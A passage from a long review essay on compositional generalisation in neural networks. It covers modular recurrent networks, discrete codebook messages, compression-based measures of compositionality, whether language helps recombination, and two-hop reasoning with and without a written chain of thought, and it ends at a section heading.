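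Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, divided a recurrent network into five or six modules, each with its own weights and its own state, a list of numbers carried from one time step to the next. The idea is that, most of the time, most things in the world do not affect each other. Two balls in a box, for example, strongly affect each other only when they collide. An ordinary recurrent network connects every unit to every other, so it would have to set five-sixths of those connections to exactly zero to keep six independent processes separate.

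The network takes in a sequence one item at a time, such as a character, a pixel or a video frame. At each step:

1. Every module computes a query from its state and compares it with the keys of the input's elements and of an extra "null" element made of zeros.
2. The modules that pay the least attention to the null element win the competition, and only they read the input. Six modules might have four winners.
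3. Each winner updates its state with its own weights. The other states stay exactly as they were.
4. The winners also read from the states of all the modules, again through attention.

In one test, the network read a short string of characters, then a run of blanks, and then had to reproduce the string. Training used 50 blanks and the test used 200. The modular network's error stayed at 0.00, while the error rose to 0.54 for a transformer and to at least 3.56 for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network. A module doesn't change when it loses the competition, so one that loses throughout the blanks can hold the characters for 200 steps as easily as for 50.

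In another test the network read images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel. It trained on images of 14 × 14 pixels and had to recognise digits in larger ones:

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| Six modules, all active | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| LSTM of the same size | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
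| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

The version with four active modules did best on the larger images, but the version with five did worse than the one with no competition, so the benefit depends on choosing the right number of active modules.

The test with bouncing balls comes closest to recombination. After training on videos of four balls, the network predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did. It also did better when trained on six to eight balls and tested on four. Doubling the LSTM's size hardly changed the difference. But these tests vary the length of a sequence, the size of an image or the number of objects. They don't leave a particular pairing of familiar values, such as red with grass, out of training, so they measure something closer to productivity than to systematicity.

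### Messages from a small codebook

In step 4 the modules can still send each other any list of numbers. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, allowed only messages made from a codebook, a short list of vectors that all the modules share. They were inspired by human language, in which two people use the same word for cats even though they may have quite different ideas of them.

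The method cuts each message into segments, replaces each segment with the nearest vector in the codebook, and joins the results. Suppose the codebook has four entries:

e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1), e₃ = (−1, 0), e₄ = (0, −1)

A module sends (0.9, 0.2, −0.1, 0.8), which is split into (0.9, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.8). The squared distances from the first segment to the four codebook entries are 0.05, 1.45, 3.65 and 2.25, so the closest entry, e₁, replaces it. For the second segment they are 1.85, 0.05, 1.45 and 3.25, so e₂ replaces it. The receiver gets (1, 0, 0, 1), in effect the two-word message "e₁ e₂". The network learns the codebook along with its other parameters. Training moves each entry towards the segments that select it, and moves the segments towards their entries with a quarter of the weight.

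A codebook with L entries and G segments allows L^G messages. The small example allows 16. With 30 entries and 15 segments, which Liu and colleagues compare to spelling out "John owns a car", there are about 10²² possible messages, so each can carry about 74 bits. That is far less than an unrestricted message can carry. According to *Codebook Features* (2023), which describes a similar bottleneck, a vector of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers can carry 16,384 bits, while eight codes chosen from 10,000 carry 91.

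A shared code could also make modules interchangeable. Suppose a planning module has learned to turn right when it receives "e₁ e₂", which a camera module sends when there is an obstacle on the left. A newly attached sonar module detects the same obstacle and sends (1.1, −0.1, 0.2, 1.1). The codebook replaces the two segments of this vector with their nearest entries, e₁ and e₂, so the planner receives the same message as it would from the camera and turns right. Without the codebook, it would receive numbers that were not in its training data and might respond wrongly.

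This works only if the two modules use the code in the same way. The codebook doesn't prevent the sonar module from using "e₁ e₂" for an obstacle on the right, so the modules have to learn a common usage, for instance by training with the same partners. The planner must also treat the segments separately to interpret a new message such as "e₂ e₁", but it may instead memorise whole messages. Liu and colleagues gave easier swapping as a reason for the design, but their main experiments changed the test conditions without swapping modules.

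One experiment used a transformer that answered questions about pictures of coloured shapes. Making the messages in its last two layers discrete raised its ordinary accuracy from 76.0% to 88.0% on questions about relations between two objects, and from 57.3% to 62.7% on questions about three. Other experiments used a network with one node for each object to predict where objects would move when pushed. After training with five objects, the network did better with two or three if its messages were discrete. The same kind of network was also tested on predicting movement in eight Atari games from unfamiliar starting points. Liu and colleagues count six significant improvements, but their p-values are below 0.05 for only five games, and the p-value for Boxing is 0.69.

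Restricting the messages worked better than applying the codebook to the modules' inputs or states, which supports the idea that the benefit comes from a common code for communication. Liu and colleagues also prove that discrete messages reduce the number of examples needed for reliable performance. But the proof, like the usual guarantee in learning theory, doesn't cover combinations that had zero probability in training.

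### Separating word meanings from word order

*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (Russin, Jo and colleagues, 2019) puts the bottleneck between two streams of a recurrent network and tests the network on SCAN. Both streams receive the command. The semantic stream turns each word into a vector that contains no information about the other words. The syntactic stream processes the words in order and computes each word's attention weight for each action in the output. The network predicts each action from the average of the semantic vectors, weighted by attention. Word order can therefore affect the output only through the attention weights.

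The syntactic stream can learn from commands such as "walk twice" to attend to the first word two times. The semantic stream can learn a vector that produces JUMP from the bare command "jump". Together they give JUMP JUMP for "jump twice", although "jump" never appeared with "twice" in training.

Over 25 training runs, the network averaged 78.4% on the "jump" split, with a median of 91.0%. The best earlier score was 69.2%, from a convolutional network. Most runs were nearly perfect and a few failed badly, perhaps because the outcome depends heavily on chance when the only training example of "jump" is the word on its own. When Russin and colleagues let the semantic stream use information from neighbouring words, the average fell to 42.3%. Letting the syntactic stream contribute directly to the choice of action did not lower the average, which was 88.7%. A context-free vector for each word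 seems to matter more than strict separation of the two streams.

On the length split, the network scored only 15.2%, about the same as networks without the bottleneck. The design also suits SCAN unusually well, because each action in SCAN comes from a single word. A stream that processes each word without its neighbours couldn't interpret "white wine", where the meaning of "white" depends on "wine".

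### Measuring compositionality by compression

These networks are supposed to learn compositional representations, but the usual principle of compositionality can't show whether they have, because a lookup table satisfies it too. In *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, Elmoznino, Jiralerspong, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that gives such tables a low score. They define a representation as compositional to the extent that it is best compressed as short sentences plus a simple function from sentences to meanings.

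Let Z be the vectors that a network produces for a large set of inputs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(Z) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs Z. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that this program has four parts:

- p, a language, which gives the probability of each sentence
- W, one sentence for each vector in Z
- f, a semantics, which turns a sentence into a vector
- corrections for whatever f gets wrong.

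The sentences are strings of arbitrary symbols, not English. The total length is

K(Z) = K(p) + K(W|p) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f)

where K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. The compositionality of Z is the ratio of this total to the part that remains once the sentences are known:

C(Z) = K(Z) / (K(f) + K(Z|W, f))

To illustrate the measure, suppose there are 100,000 vectors, each with 300 8-bit numbers. Each vector has a three-word sentence drawn from a vocabulary of ten words, and all 1,000 possible sentences are equally likely. Encoding a sentence takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, so the sentences for all the vectors take about 997,000 bits. Assume that f makes no errors, and ignore the few lines of code that any such program needs.

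If the vectors for the 1,000 sentences are unrelated, f has to be a table with 1,000 entries of 2,400 bits each, or 2.4 million bits. Then

C = (997,000 + 2,400,000) / 2,400,000 ≈ 1.4

Now suppose that each word has its own vector of 100 numbers, and that the vector for a sentence is just its three word vectors in a row. Then f needs only ten entries of 800 bits each, or 8,000 bits, and

C = (997,000 + 8,000) / 8,000 ≈ 126

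The second f also gives the right vector for a sentence that never occurred in the data, as long as its words did, whereas a table has no entry for that sentence. The table also grows exponentially with sentence length, while the list of word vectors stays the same size.

The measure is also low, as one would want, for constant and smoothly varying representations. A representation that is always the same vector is easy to compress, but it has no variation for sentences to express. A smoothly varying one needs large corrections because discrete sentences can only approximate it. The measure also allows for degrees of compositionality. A language with a few idioms needs a few extra table entries, which lowers its score without making it non-compositional.

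Nobody can compute C(Z), because no general method finds the shortest program for arbitrary data, and here the search would have to cover every combination of language, sentences and semantics. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore computed C only for artificial representations whose construction they knew. For real data, they fixed the sentences in advance and estimated how hard it was to predict the vectors from those sentences. They trained a network on more and more examples and added up its prediction errors along the way, so a mapping the network learns quickly counts as simple.

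They applied this to codes that pairs of networks had invented to communicate about objects. With ordinary training the estimate was 1, the lowest possible, so the code was arbitrary even though the networks communicated successfully. The estimate was higher when the experimenters periodically reset the networks and taught them the previous generation's code, which favours codes that are easy to learn. The estimates for English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese were about equal, but this is weak evidence about the languages because the sentences were machine translations of the same captions, their "meanings" were vectors from a multilingual network, and the comparison assumed that all five languages are equally expressive.

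Elmoznino and colleagues leave it to future work to test how the measure C relates to success on new combinations. A simple f should generalise better, but C describes only a representation, and Montero and colleagues had already found that a good representation isn't always enough for a network to generalise.

### Whether modules specialise

A modular network can recombine its skills only if different modules learn different skills. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 networks to find out when modules specialise in this way. Each task had between 2 and 32 rules, such as different weighted sums of two numbers, and each input indicated which rule to apply. The modular networks had one module per rule. The experimenters assigned a module to each rule in one version, while the network had to learn the assignment in the others.

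Networks with a built-in assignment of rules to modules did best in most comparisons, including on longer sequences and more widely spread inputs than in training. Networks that had to learn the assignment beat undivided networks only by a small margin. In the networks that learned it, some modules did almost nothing while others handled several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Training rewards right answers, which modules can produce even when they don't divide the rules cleanly. Lack of data can't explain the problem, because every training step used new examples. Distraction by irrelevant input can't fully explain it either, since the problem persisted when only the rule could determine the choice of module.

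In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) explain part of the problem mathematically. They studied linear networks whose inputs describe an object both by its features (say large, red and square) and by a unique label, such as its position in a row. Three two-valued features give eight objects. A network that used only the features could learn the relevant outputs from three suitable examples, and four random examples would be enough 91% of the time. A network that relies on the labels has to be trained on all eight. Jarvis and colleagues prove that in their family of tasks an undivided network always relies partly on the labels. Separate modules for different outputs don't fully solve this, because the network becomes systematic only if one module handles the features and another the labels, with no overlap.

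The same pattern appeared in a network that read three handwritten digits side by side. The network had to name each digit and also pick the whole three-digit number from 1,000 options. When the two tasks shared the whole network, the second interfered with the first, and digit recognition generalised poorly. It generalised well when each task had its own half of the network. Each of the 1,000 options is a conjunction of three digits, so the split kept these conjunctive features out of the half that had to recognise digits in new combinations.

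This counts against the idea that modules are interchangeable. Jarvis and colleagues also report that the modules of recurrent independent mechanisms tended to become coupled, and worked consistently only with the modules they had been trained with.

### Modular networks since 2025

More recent work confirms that dividing a network in the right way helps. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), networks learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs with part of the input range missing from training. A network with a separate module for each input extended the function correctly into the missing region. A fully connected network and one with a narrow middle layer both failed to do so, which shows that a bottleneck alone wasn't enough. The function was an easy case, because its logarithm is a sum of one term for each input.

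Finding the division by training remains difficult. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that training finds clean compositional solutions only within a narrow range of depths and connection densities, even when such solutions exist outside it. Competition can help: in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), groups of neurons competed for images, and specialised modules emerged without anyone specifying what each should specialise in.

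*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) comes close to demonstrating swappable parts in a network that had learned several operations on binary numbers. The researchers extracted a small part of the network for each operation and chained the parts to compute a(a + b), once as a × (a + b) and once as a² + ab. With suitable settings, both chains did at least as well as the full network, without retraining. However, the researchers specified the chains themselves, and between steps they converted each part's output back into the binary format of the original tasks, which served as a shared discrete code.

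Plain networks may also be more modular than they look. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examined recurrent networks trained on several tasks. In one type of network, individual units seemed to contribute to every task, but unrelated tasks used separate combinations of units. This fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that ordinary training can produce reusable parts. It also makes the absence of visible modules weak evidence that a network has none.

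### Why the transformer is still standard

None of these designs has displaced the transformer. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, which argues for societies of small specialised models, concedes that scaling up large general models is still the dominant approach. The closest widely used design to competing modules is the mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small networks called experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) describes this design as now ubiquitous in large language models. But the experts are part of a transformer, and they pass on continuous vectors instead of codebook entries.

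The experts don't divide the work by subject. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that text from sources as different as scientific papers and computer code was spread fairly evenly over most of them. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that stays active whatever the domain. Wang and colleagues found that the overlap in experts was about 60% for entirely different questions, and no higher when different models answered the same question. But *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that experts in the late layers do specialise in narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in mathematical text. Bengio's theory should predict experts more like these than an expert on medicine, since closing a bracket is a reusable operation. The routing patterns don't show whether such experts can work in new combinations.

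Goyal and Bengio acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to combine their proposed biases efficiently in one system. In a short statement, Bengio also predicted that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap" between neural networks and people. Scaled-up transformers have since narrowed that gap considerably without codebooks or separate streams for syntax. *From Frege to ChatGPT*, the 2024 review by Russin and colleagues, suggests that this may be because learning to predict text from so many sources works like meta-learning, and a language model acquires in training some of the preferences that these designs build in by hand.

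## Whether learning from language improves recombination

Large language models show that a network trained on text can recombine a great deal, but not whether language is the reason. The claim that it is could mean that language helps a learner form better abstractions, or that a learner can't recombine without it. Measuring how much descriptions help a network can't show that recombination requires language, because the network might have been able to recombine without them.

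Researchers measure how much descriptions help by training similar networks on the same tasks with and without them, then testing the networks on tasks without descriptions.

### Learning by guessing a description

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, used puzzles about pictures. The network sees four images that share a concept, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and has to decide whether a fifth image fits. The 9,000 training puzzles had captions. On a new puzzle the network has to write its own:

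1. One part of the network looks at the four images and proposes ten descriptions.
2. Another part, which has learned to judge how well a description fits an image, scores each proposal on the four images.
3. The network keeps the best description and uses it to judge the fifth image.

The network trained with captions got 70% of the test puzzles right, compared with 64% for the best network trained without them and 50% for guessing. On validation puzzles whose concept had never appeared in training, the two networks scored 72% and 62% respectively. The captions use only about 30 words, so the caption for a new concept usually combines familiar words in a new way, which makes these puzzles a fair test of recombination. Even when given the correct caption, the network trained with captions scored only 80% on the new concepts.

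Andreas and colleagues also tested the method on text editing. The network saw five words changed by a hidden rule and had to apply the rule to a sixth. It got 76% right, against 62% without language. On validation tasks, a network that proposed a single description scored 66%, the same as the network without language, while one that proposed 100 and kept the best scored 80%. So the benefit came from generating many candidate rules and checking them against the examples. Sentences suit this search because a different short sentence often states another sensible rule, whereas a random change to a network's weights seldom produces one.

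### Predicting captions during training

A network can also learn from descriptions without using them to make decisions. In *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019) trained a network to predict the captions from its internal representation of the images, then removed the captioning part before the test. On a larger set of the same picture puzzles, this network scored 67.3%, compared with 60.6% for a network trained without captions and 66.6% for the method of Andreas and colleagues.

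The two methods differed more on photographs of birds. The network saw one photograph of each of five unfamiliar species and had to sort new photographs among them. Predicting captions during training raised the score from 58.0% to 61.2%, but making the network decide from a description it had written lowered it to 54.0%. Some of those descriptions were wrong about the bird. Andreas and colleagues had also tried caption prediction as an extra training task, but it did not improve results on their test puzzles. Mu and colleagues attributed this to the fact that only one of the two image encoders in that earlier network learned from the captions.

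Mu and colleagues then scrambled the captions to see what made them useful. Shuffling the words within each caption made little difference on the picture puzzles, even though these concepts are spatial relations, where word order determines which shape is on the left. The network apparently used the captions as lists of relevant parts and inferred the relation from the images. Word order did matter for the bird captions. Mu and colleagues think lists of attributes would probably bring similar gains, although ordinary descriptions are easier to collect and don't require anyone to decide in advance which attributes matter.

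### Whether words or abstractions do the work

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, compared descriptions that differed in how abstract they were. Their agent uncovers tiles on a 4 × 4 grid and tries to find all the red ones while turning over as few white ones as possible. People created some of the patterns by filling in missing tiles one at a time to make the pattern follow a very simple rule. A network that had learned the statistics of those patterns generated a control set. People did better on the human patterns, but an agent trained on those patterns did better on the control set, which suggests that it had learned something different from what people see in them.

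Kumar and colleagues next trained agents to predict a description of each pattern as they played. The results depended on the kind of description:

| What the agent learned to predict | Effect |
|---|---|
| Descriptions written by people, with phrases like "U shape" | Better on human patterns, worse on control patterns |
| Sentences listing the row and column of every red tile | Still better on control patterns than on human ones |
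| Programs made of basic drawing commands | No significant difference between the two sets |
| Programs that could also use a learned library of routines | Better on human patterns than on control patterns |

Patterns that people described briefly also tended to have short programs when the library was available. In one case, a library routine stood for the same thing as the phrase "U shape". Programs with abstractions produced the human-like preference without any English, while English sentences without abstractions did not produce it. Abstraction therefore seems to be what helps, and ordinary language is one source of it.

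This experiment measured how closely an agent resembles people, not how well it handles held-out combinations. The agent did worse on the control patterns, which shows that resembling people helps only on tasks that suit human concepts.

### Robots that take instructions in sentences

Jang based much of his case for language as the structure of generalisation on a robot described in *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022). The robot learned 100 tasks from 25,877 demonstrations. Of these tasks, 21 used one set of objects and 79 used another, so the researchers could later test the robot on combinations of objects that had never appeared together. They specified each task with either a sentence encoded as a vector or a video of a person doing it.

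On 28 untrained tasks, the robot succeeded 32% of the time with sentences and 4% with videos. (The paper also gives a figure of 44%, but this leaves out the tasks on which the robot never succeeded.) Averaging the results for individual tasks shows where the difference arose:

| Tasks | Sentence | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 40% | 24% |
| Untrained, objects from one set | 48% | 19% |
| Untrained, objects from both sets | 29% | 2% |

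Only four untrained tasks used objects from one set, so the 48% is a rough figure. But the robot clearly handled new combinations of objects much better when it was given a sentence. With a sentence, most of its failures were physical, such as not closing the gripper or narrowly missing a bowl.

Like Jang's essay, BC-Z doesn't compare sentences with separate codes for actions and objects, although such codes could easily express commands as simple as "place bottle in red bowl". Jang and colleagues did try giving each whole task its own code number, which worked as well as a sentence on trained tasks (42%). But these numbers can't specify an untrained task, because they have no parts to recombine.

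Newer robots often start from a network that has already learned from huge amounts of text and images, but this hasn't made them recombine reliably. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), the model SmolVLA learned to pick up objects that each appeared in three of five regions. Its success rate was 44% on familiar pairings of object and region, and 0% on the others. On the unfamiliar pairings it no longer reached for the right object, which suggests it had learned where each object usually was rather than what its name meant. BC-Z had far more varied training, with objects in random positions.

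*Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) reports a similar drop in larger models. π0.5 succeeded on 94% of its original tasks, but averaged about 36% when the target object, the target region or the scene changed. GR00T N1.7 fell from 95% to 8%.

The best recent result is Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), which reports "first signs of compositional generalization". The model could operate kitchen appliances that were new to it and fold laundry on a type of robot for which it had no laundry-folding data. It contains a four-billion-parameter language model, but the company credits the training recipe more than the architecture, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. One would have to train the same robot without the language model to find out how much it contributes.

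### What the environment contributes

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, found that factors other than language had large effects on generalisation. They trained a fairly standard network to follow instructions in a simulated 3D room. During training, it lifted every object but put only some of them on a bed or a tray. When instructed to put one of the other objects there, it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

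They then repeated a smaller version of this task, with only three objects to practise putting on the bed and seven for the test. Performance on the test objects was 63% in the 3D room but 40% in a flat grid that the agent saw from above. When the view of the grid stayed centred on the agent as it moved, performance rose to 60%. The instructions were the same each time, so language can't explain the difference. An agent at the centre of its own view can probably reuse what it has learned wherever it is, which would explain the improvement.

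The variety of words used in training also had a large effect. Hill and colleagues taught the agent to obey instructions such as "find a not box", meaning anything but the box, and tested it on words it had never met with "not". The room held two objects, so guessing would be right half the time. The agent scored 40% after practising negation with six words, 60% after 40 words and 78% after 100. With six words, it tended to go to the object it was supposed to avoid.

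Hill and colleagues compared agents trained with and without language. Each agent had to collect all the objects of one type, such as red squares, from a grid that also contained four objects of another type. One agent received an instruction naming the right type, while the other had to pick an object and see whether it earned a reward. The researchers then tested both agents on colour–shape combinations absent from training, counting only attempts in which the first object was correct. Both did much better than chance, and with more training the gap between them almost disappeared.

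Hill and colleagues call this result inconclusive, and the task is undemanding. After finding one red square, the agent only has to find others that look the same. It doesn't have to work out what a new combination means, as someone does on first hearing "red grass". The result still shows that an agent can learn to use both colour and shape without hearing their names.

### Codes that networks invent

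A language unlike those people speak could also help recombination. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) had pairs of networks invent their own codes. A sender sees an object with two to four attributes and produces a short string of symbols, and a receiver has to reconstruct the object from that string. The researchers trained each pair on 90% of the possible objects and tested it on the rest.

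They measured how compositional a code was in three ways. One checks whether each position in the string is about a single attribute. The score for a position is

(I(s, a₁) − I(s, a₂)) / H(s)

where s is the symbol in that position, H(s) is how much the symbol varies, and I(s, a) is how much it reveals about attribute a. The attribute it reveals most about is a₁, and a₂ comes second. If the first symbol always gives the colour and the second always gives the shape, both positions score 1. If a symbol reveals equally much about both attributes, it scores 0. The score for the code is the average over all positions.

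With enough possible objects, the networks handled new combinations almost perfectly, but their accuracy was largely unrelated to how compositional their codes were. Of 141 settings, only four showed a significant correlation between accuracy on new combinations and any of the three measures of compositionality. In one setting, codes with over 98% accuracy had position scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

Chaabouni and colleagues analysed one successful code, whose messages had three symbols. The receiver could identify the first attribute 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol was useless by itself but resolved the cases that the other two left ambiguous. This is a little like English, where a neighbouring word can show which sense of "bank" somebody means.

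These results count against the idea that recombination requires a compositional code, but the test was lenient. With two attributes of 100 values each, training on 90% of the objects shows each value with about 90 of the 100 values of the other attribute. A compositional code may matter more when training covers fewer combinations. Chaabouni and colleagues also found that compositional codes generalised fairly reliably. Among codes with a position score above 0.5, 90% reached an accuracy of more than 80% on new combinations.

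When Chaabouni and colleagues kept the sender fixed and trained a new receiver, the new receiver learned compositional codes faster and understood new combinations better. For receivers of the original design, the position score had a correlation of 0.87 with learning speed and 0.80 with accuracy on new combinations. This advantage may depend on the task. Kharitonov (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, reports tasks on which non-compositional codes were as good or better on both measures. If the advantage holds for people, the structure of human languages may partly reflect what children can learn easily, and so be weaker evidence about which abstractions recombine well.

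### Labels with shared parts

Children hear "red ball" and "red truck", and the shared word shows that the two things have something in common. *Complexity Induction* (Abramov, 2026) tested a simple version of this idea on images of three shapes in four colours, with two of the twelve combinations left out of training. The network treated each name, such as "red-circle", as a single label.

With ordinary labels, the network never identified a missing combination. A label such as "red-circle" was wrong for every training image, so the network learned never to give it. Abramov then gave partial credit for names that shared a word, in proportion to the number of shared letters. A blue circle counted fully as "blue-circle" and, before rescaling, 6/13 as "red-circle". The network then identified 71% of the red circles and 57% of the yellow triangles, neither of which it had seen in training. With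 a different pair left out, it identified 42% of the green circles but almost none of the blue triangles.

Abramov next took a network trained on ordinary labels and retrained only its final layer with partial credit, which worked about as well or better. The network must already have separated colour from shape to some extent and lacked only a way to connect the parts to the missing names. Adding copies of images with wrong but related labels improved the separation further, while random wrong labels mostly made it worse.

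Abramov hypothesises from this that language is structurally necessary for turning perception into compositional thought. The experiment can't support such a large claim. It used one small network and twelve kinds of picture, and partial credit supplied the information about shared parts that the ordinary labels had left out. If anything, the partial separation of colour and shape under ordinary labels suggests that perception can produce some compositional structure by itself.

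### Thinking without language

The evidence against a general need for language comes mostly from people. People with severe aphasia have lost most of their ability to speak and understand language, usually after a stroke. Some can still do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect, and solve logic puzzles. A person may be unable to tell "the man chased the lion" from "the lion chased the man" and still know that 12 − 5 differs from 5 − 12. Both tasks require keeping track of which part fills which role, so this kind of binding can survive the loss of grammar.

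Brain scans support the same conclusion. The areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little when people do arithmetic or solve logic problems. In 2024, the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues used such evidence to argue that language is mainly a tool for communication. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) also cites imaging work on how the brain's language system is distinct from the other systems it works with.

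Language can still be a good source of abstractions. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) accepts that people can think without engaging the brain's language areas, but recommends natural language to engineers as a "vast reservoir of human concepts".

However, adults with aphasia had language for decades before they lost it, so they may have learned concepts like "cause" and "minus" through words and kept them afterwards. Scans of healthy adults leave the same possibility open, since they show which brain areas a task uses now, not how the person became able to do it.

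Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, develops this side of the argument using AI. He observes that the only AI systems good at reasoning across many subjects are those trained extensively on language. He attributes this to compression, since language leaves out most detail and keeps what people care about, which makes prediction and inference manageable. Half a minute of low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, almost as much as the whole text of *War and Peace*. Rothschild concludes that exposure to language can by itself unlock considerable cognitive abilities, but he leaves open how far it did so in humans.

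His comparison has a weakness. People wrote the text, so a network trained on it learns abstractions that humans had already formed, and systems trained on video don't get that help. The network's success therefore shows that language can pass abstractions on, but not that they originally came from language.

The objection about earlier exposure to language does not apply to infants and animals. Tenenbaum points out that mice, which have no language and brains about a thousand times smaller than ours, can work out how to move and handle objects in situations they have never met. He thinks that brains are built from the start to model the world, and that children think flexibly well before they talk. But mice and infants show only modest recombination, much simpler than algebra or planning a wedding. Adults with aphasia show rich recombination, but they have had a lifetime of language, so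 neither they nor infants and animals show whether rich recombination could develop with no language at all. Tenenbaum thinks that language vastly extends what people can do, partly by helping them recombine models of the world that they already have.

### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun argues in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that machines should learn their abstractions from sensory data. A network can't predict every pixel of a video, because most of the detail is unpredictable. He proposes that it instead learn an encoder, which turns each scene into a representation that omits the unpredictable detail, together with a predictor, which works out the next representation from the current one. LeCun compares this to the gas law, which relates pressure to volume and temperature without specifying the position of each molecule.

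LeCun and Bengio largely agree up to this point. Both think that pixels are the wrong variables and that good abstractions are those that make prediction possible. Both approaches also risk making prediction trivial. Bengio's attention mechanism might settle on trivial predictions, and LeCun's encoder might give the same output for every scene, which would make prediction perfect but useless. LeCun calls this collapse and describes preventing it as the main difficulty.

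LeCun and Bengio differ over language. LeCun argues that a machine should search for solutions in an abstract, continuous space rather than in words, and he believes that people do the same. His example of learning without words is an infant of about eight months who repeatedly throws toys off a high chair and watches them fall. By ten months, most infants have learned that unsupported objects fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't. An infant who expects a new toy to fall applies a general rule to a new object, as Bengio's listeners do with the "ZOG".

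When James Manyika asks how such a system would deal with compositionality, LeCun proposes a hierarchy in which lower levels would make detailed predictions about the near future and higher levels would drop detail to predict further ahead. This explains how a system could move between levels such as chemistry and psychology, but not how it would understand red grass, because colour and object belong to the same level of description. A representation can predict lawns very well while treating "green" and "grass" as one feature.

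The image models that Uselis and colleagues tested allow a rough comparison of learning with and without language. DINO learned from images alone and CLIP from images with captions, and neither was reliable on new combinations. Learning from sensory data doesn't guarantee separate factors, even with captions added on a very large scale.

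## Recombining knowledge by reasoning in words

Language can also help a network after training by letting it write down intermediate results. A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer. These steps can turn one unfamiliar combination into several familiar ones, although they add no new facts about the world.

In the earlier example, a model had learned that Ada's mother is Beth and that Beth was born in Leeds, but couldn't combine the two facts without writing out the intermediate step. To write "Ada's mother is Beth" first, the model only has to reproduce a fact it has learned. "Beth" is then part of its input, and it can complete the sentence "Beth was born in" by reproducing the second fact. Apart from the two facts, the model only needs to have learned to identify the person first.

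Looking up one fact at a time saves a lot of learning. Suppose there are 1,000 people and ten relations that each lead from one person to another, such as mother, doctor and employer. A model then has 10,000 facts to learn, but there are 100,000 two-step questions ("Who is Ada's mother's doctor?") and a million three-step ones. A model that looks up each step in turn can answer all of them from the 10,000 facts.

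### Facts learned separately

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with invented facts, so that no model could have seen the answers before. They used 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-step question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both directly and with the middle step written out. For the other 243, the training data contained only the two facts, in separate documents and each worded 30 different ways. The models were then tested on the two-step questions for those 243 pairs.

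Balesni and colleagues trained four existing models on these data: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the individual facts and reached high accuracy on the test questions when they wrote out the middle step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Llama and Qwen didn't show even a slight preference for the right city, assigning the correct answers about the same probability as answers shuffled among the questions. Although the training data included both ways of answering equally often, only writing out the middle step generalised to new people.

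One possible cause is the order in which the layers store the two facts. To test this, Balesni and colleagues made Llama learn the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later ones, but its direct answers stayed close to chance. Training it to represent the middle person internally didn't help either, because it learned to do so only for the training questions. They suspect that the network represents "Hay" differently when the name is an answer than when it is the subject of a question. If so, writing the name down would convert the first representation into the second.

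Llama could combine two facts silently at least some of the time when both had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among facts about ten other couples. The most convincing evidence that models can silently combine separately learned facts, though not reliably, came from pairing an invented fact with a real one. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language without writing "Scala" first. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so perfect combination would have given about 64%.

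Facts from such late training may be harder to combine than facts from a model's main training. But *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that silent two-step reasoning barely emerges from ordinary training either. In its test, models had to give a birth year that they could reach only through an intermediate person. Only the largest transformers, with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, got about 50% right, and adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing. On the one-step version without background text, every model scored at least 99%. The paper also notes that a model taking two silent steps for each written one could reason twice as deeply in a chain of thought of the same length.

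### Passing through the middle variable

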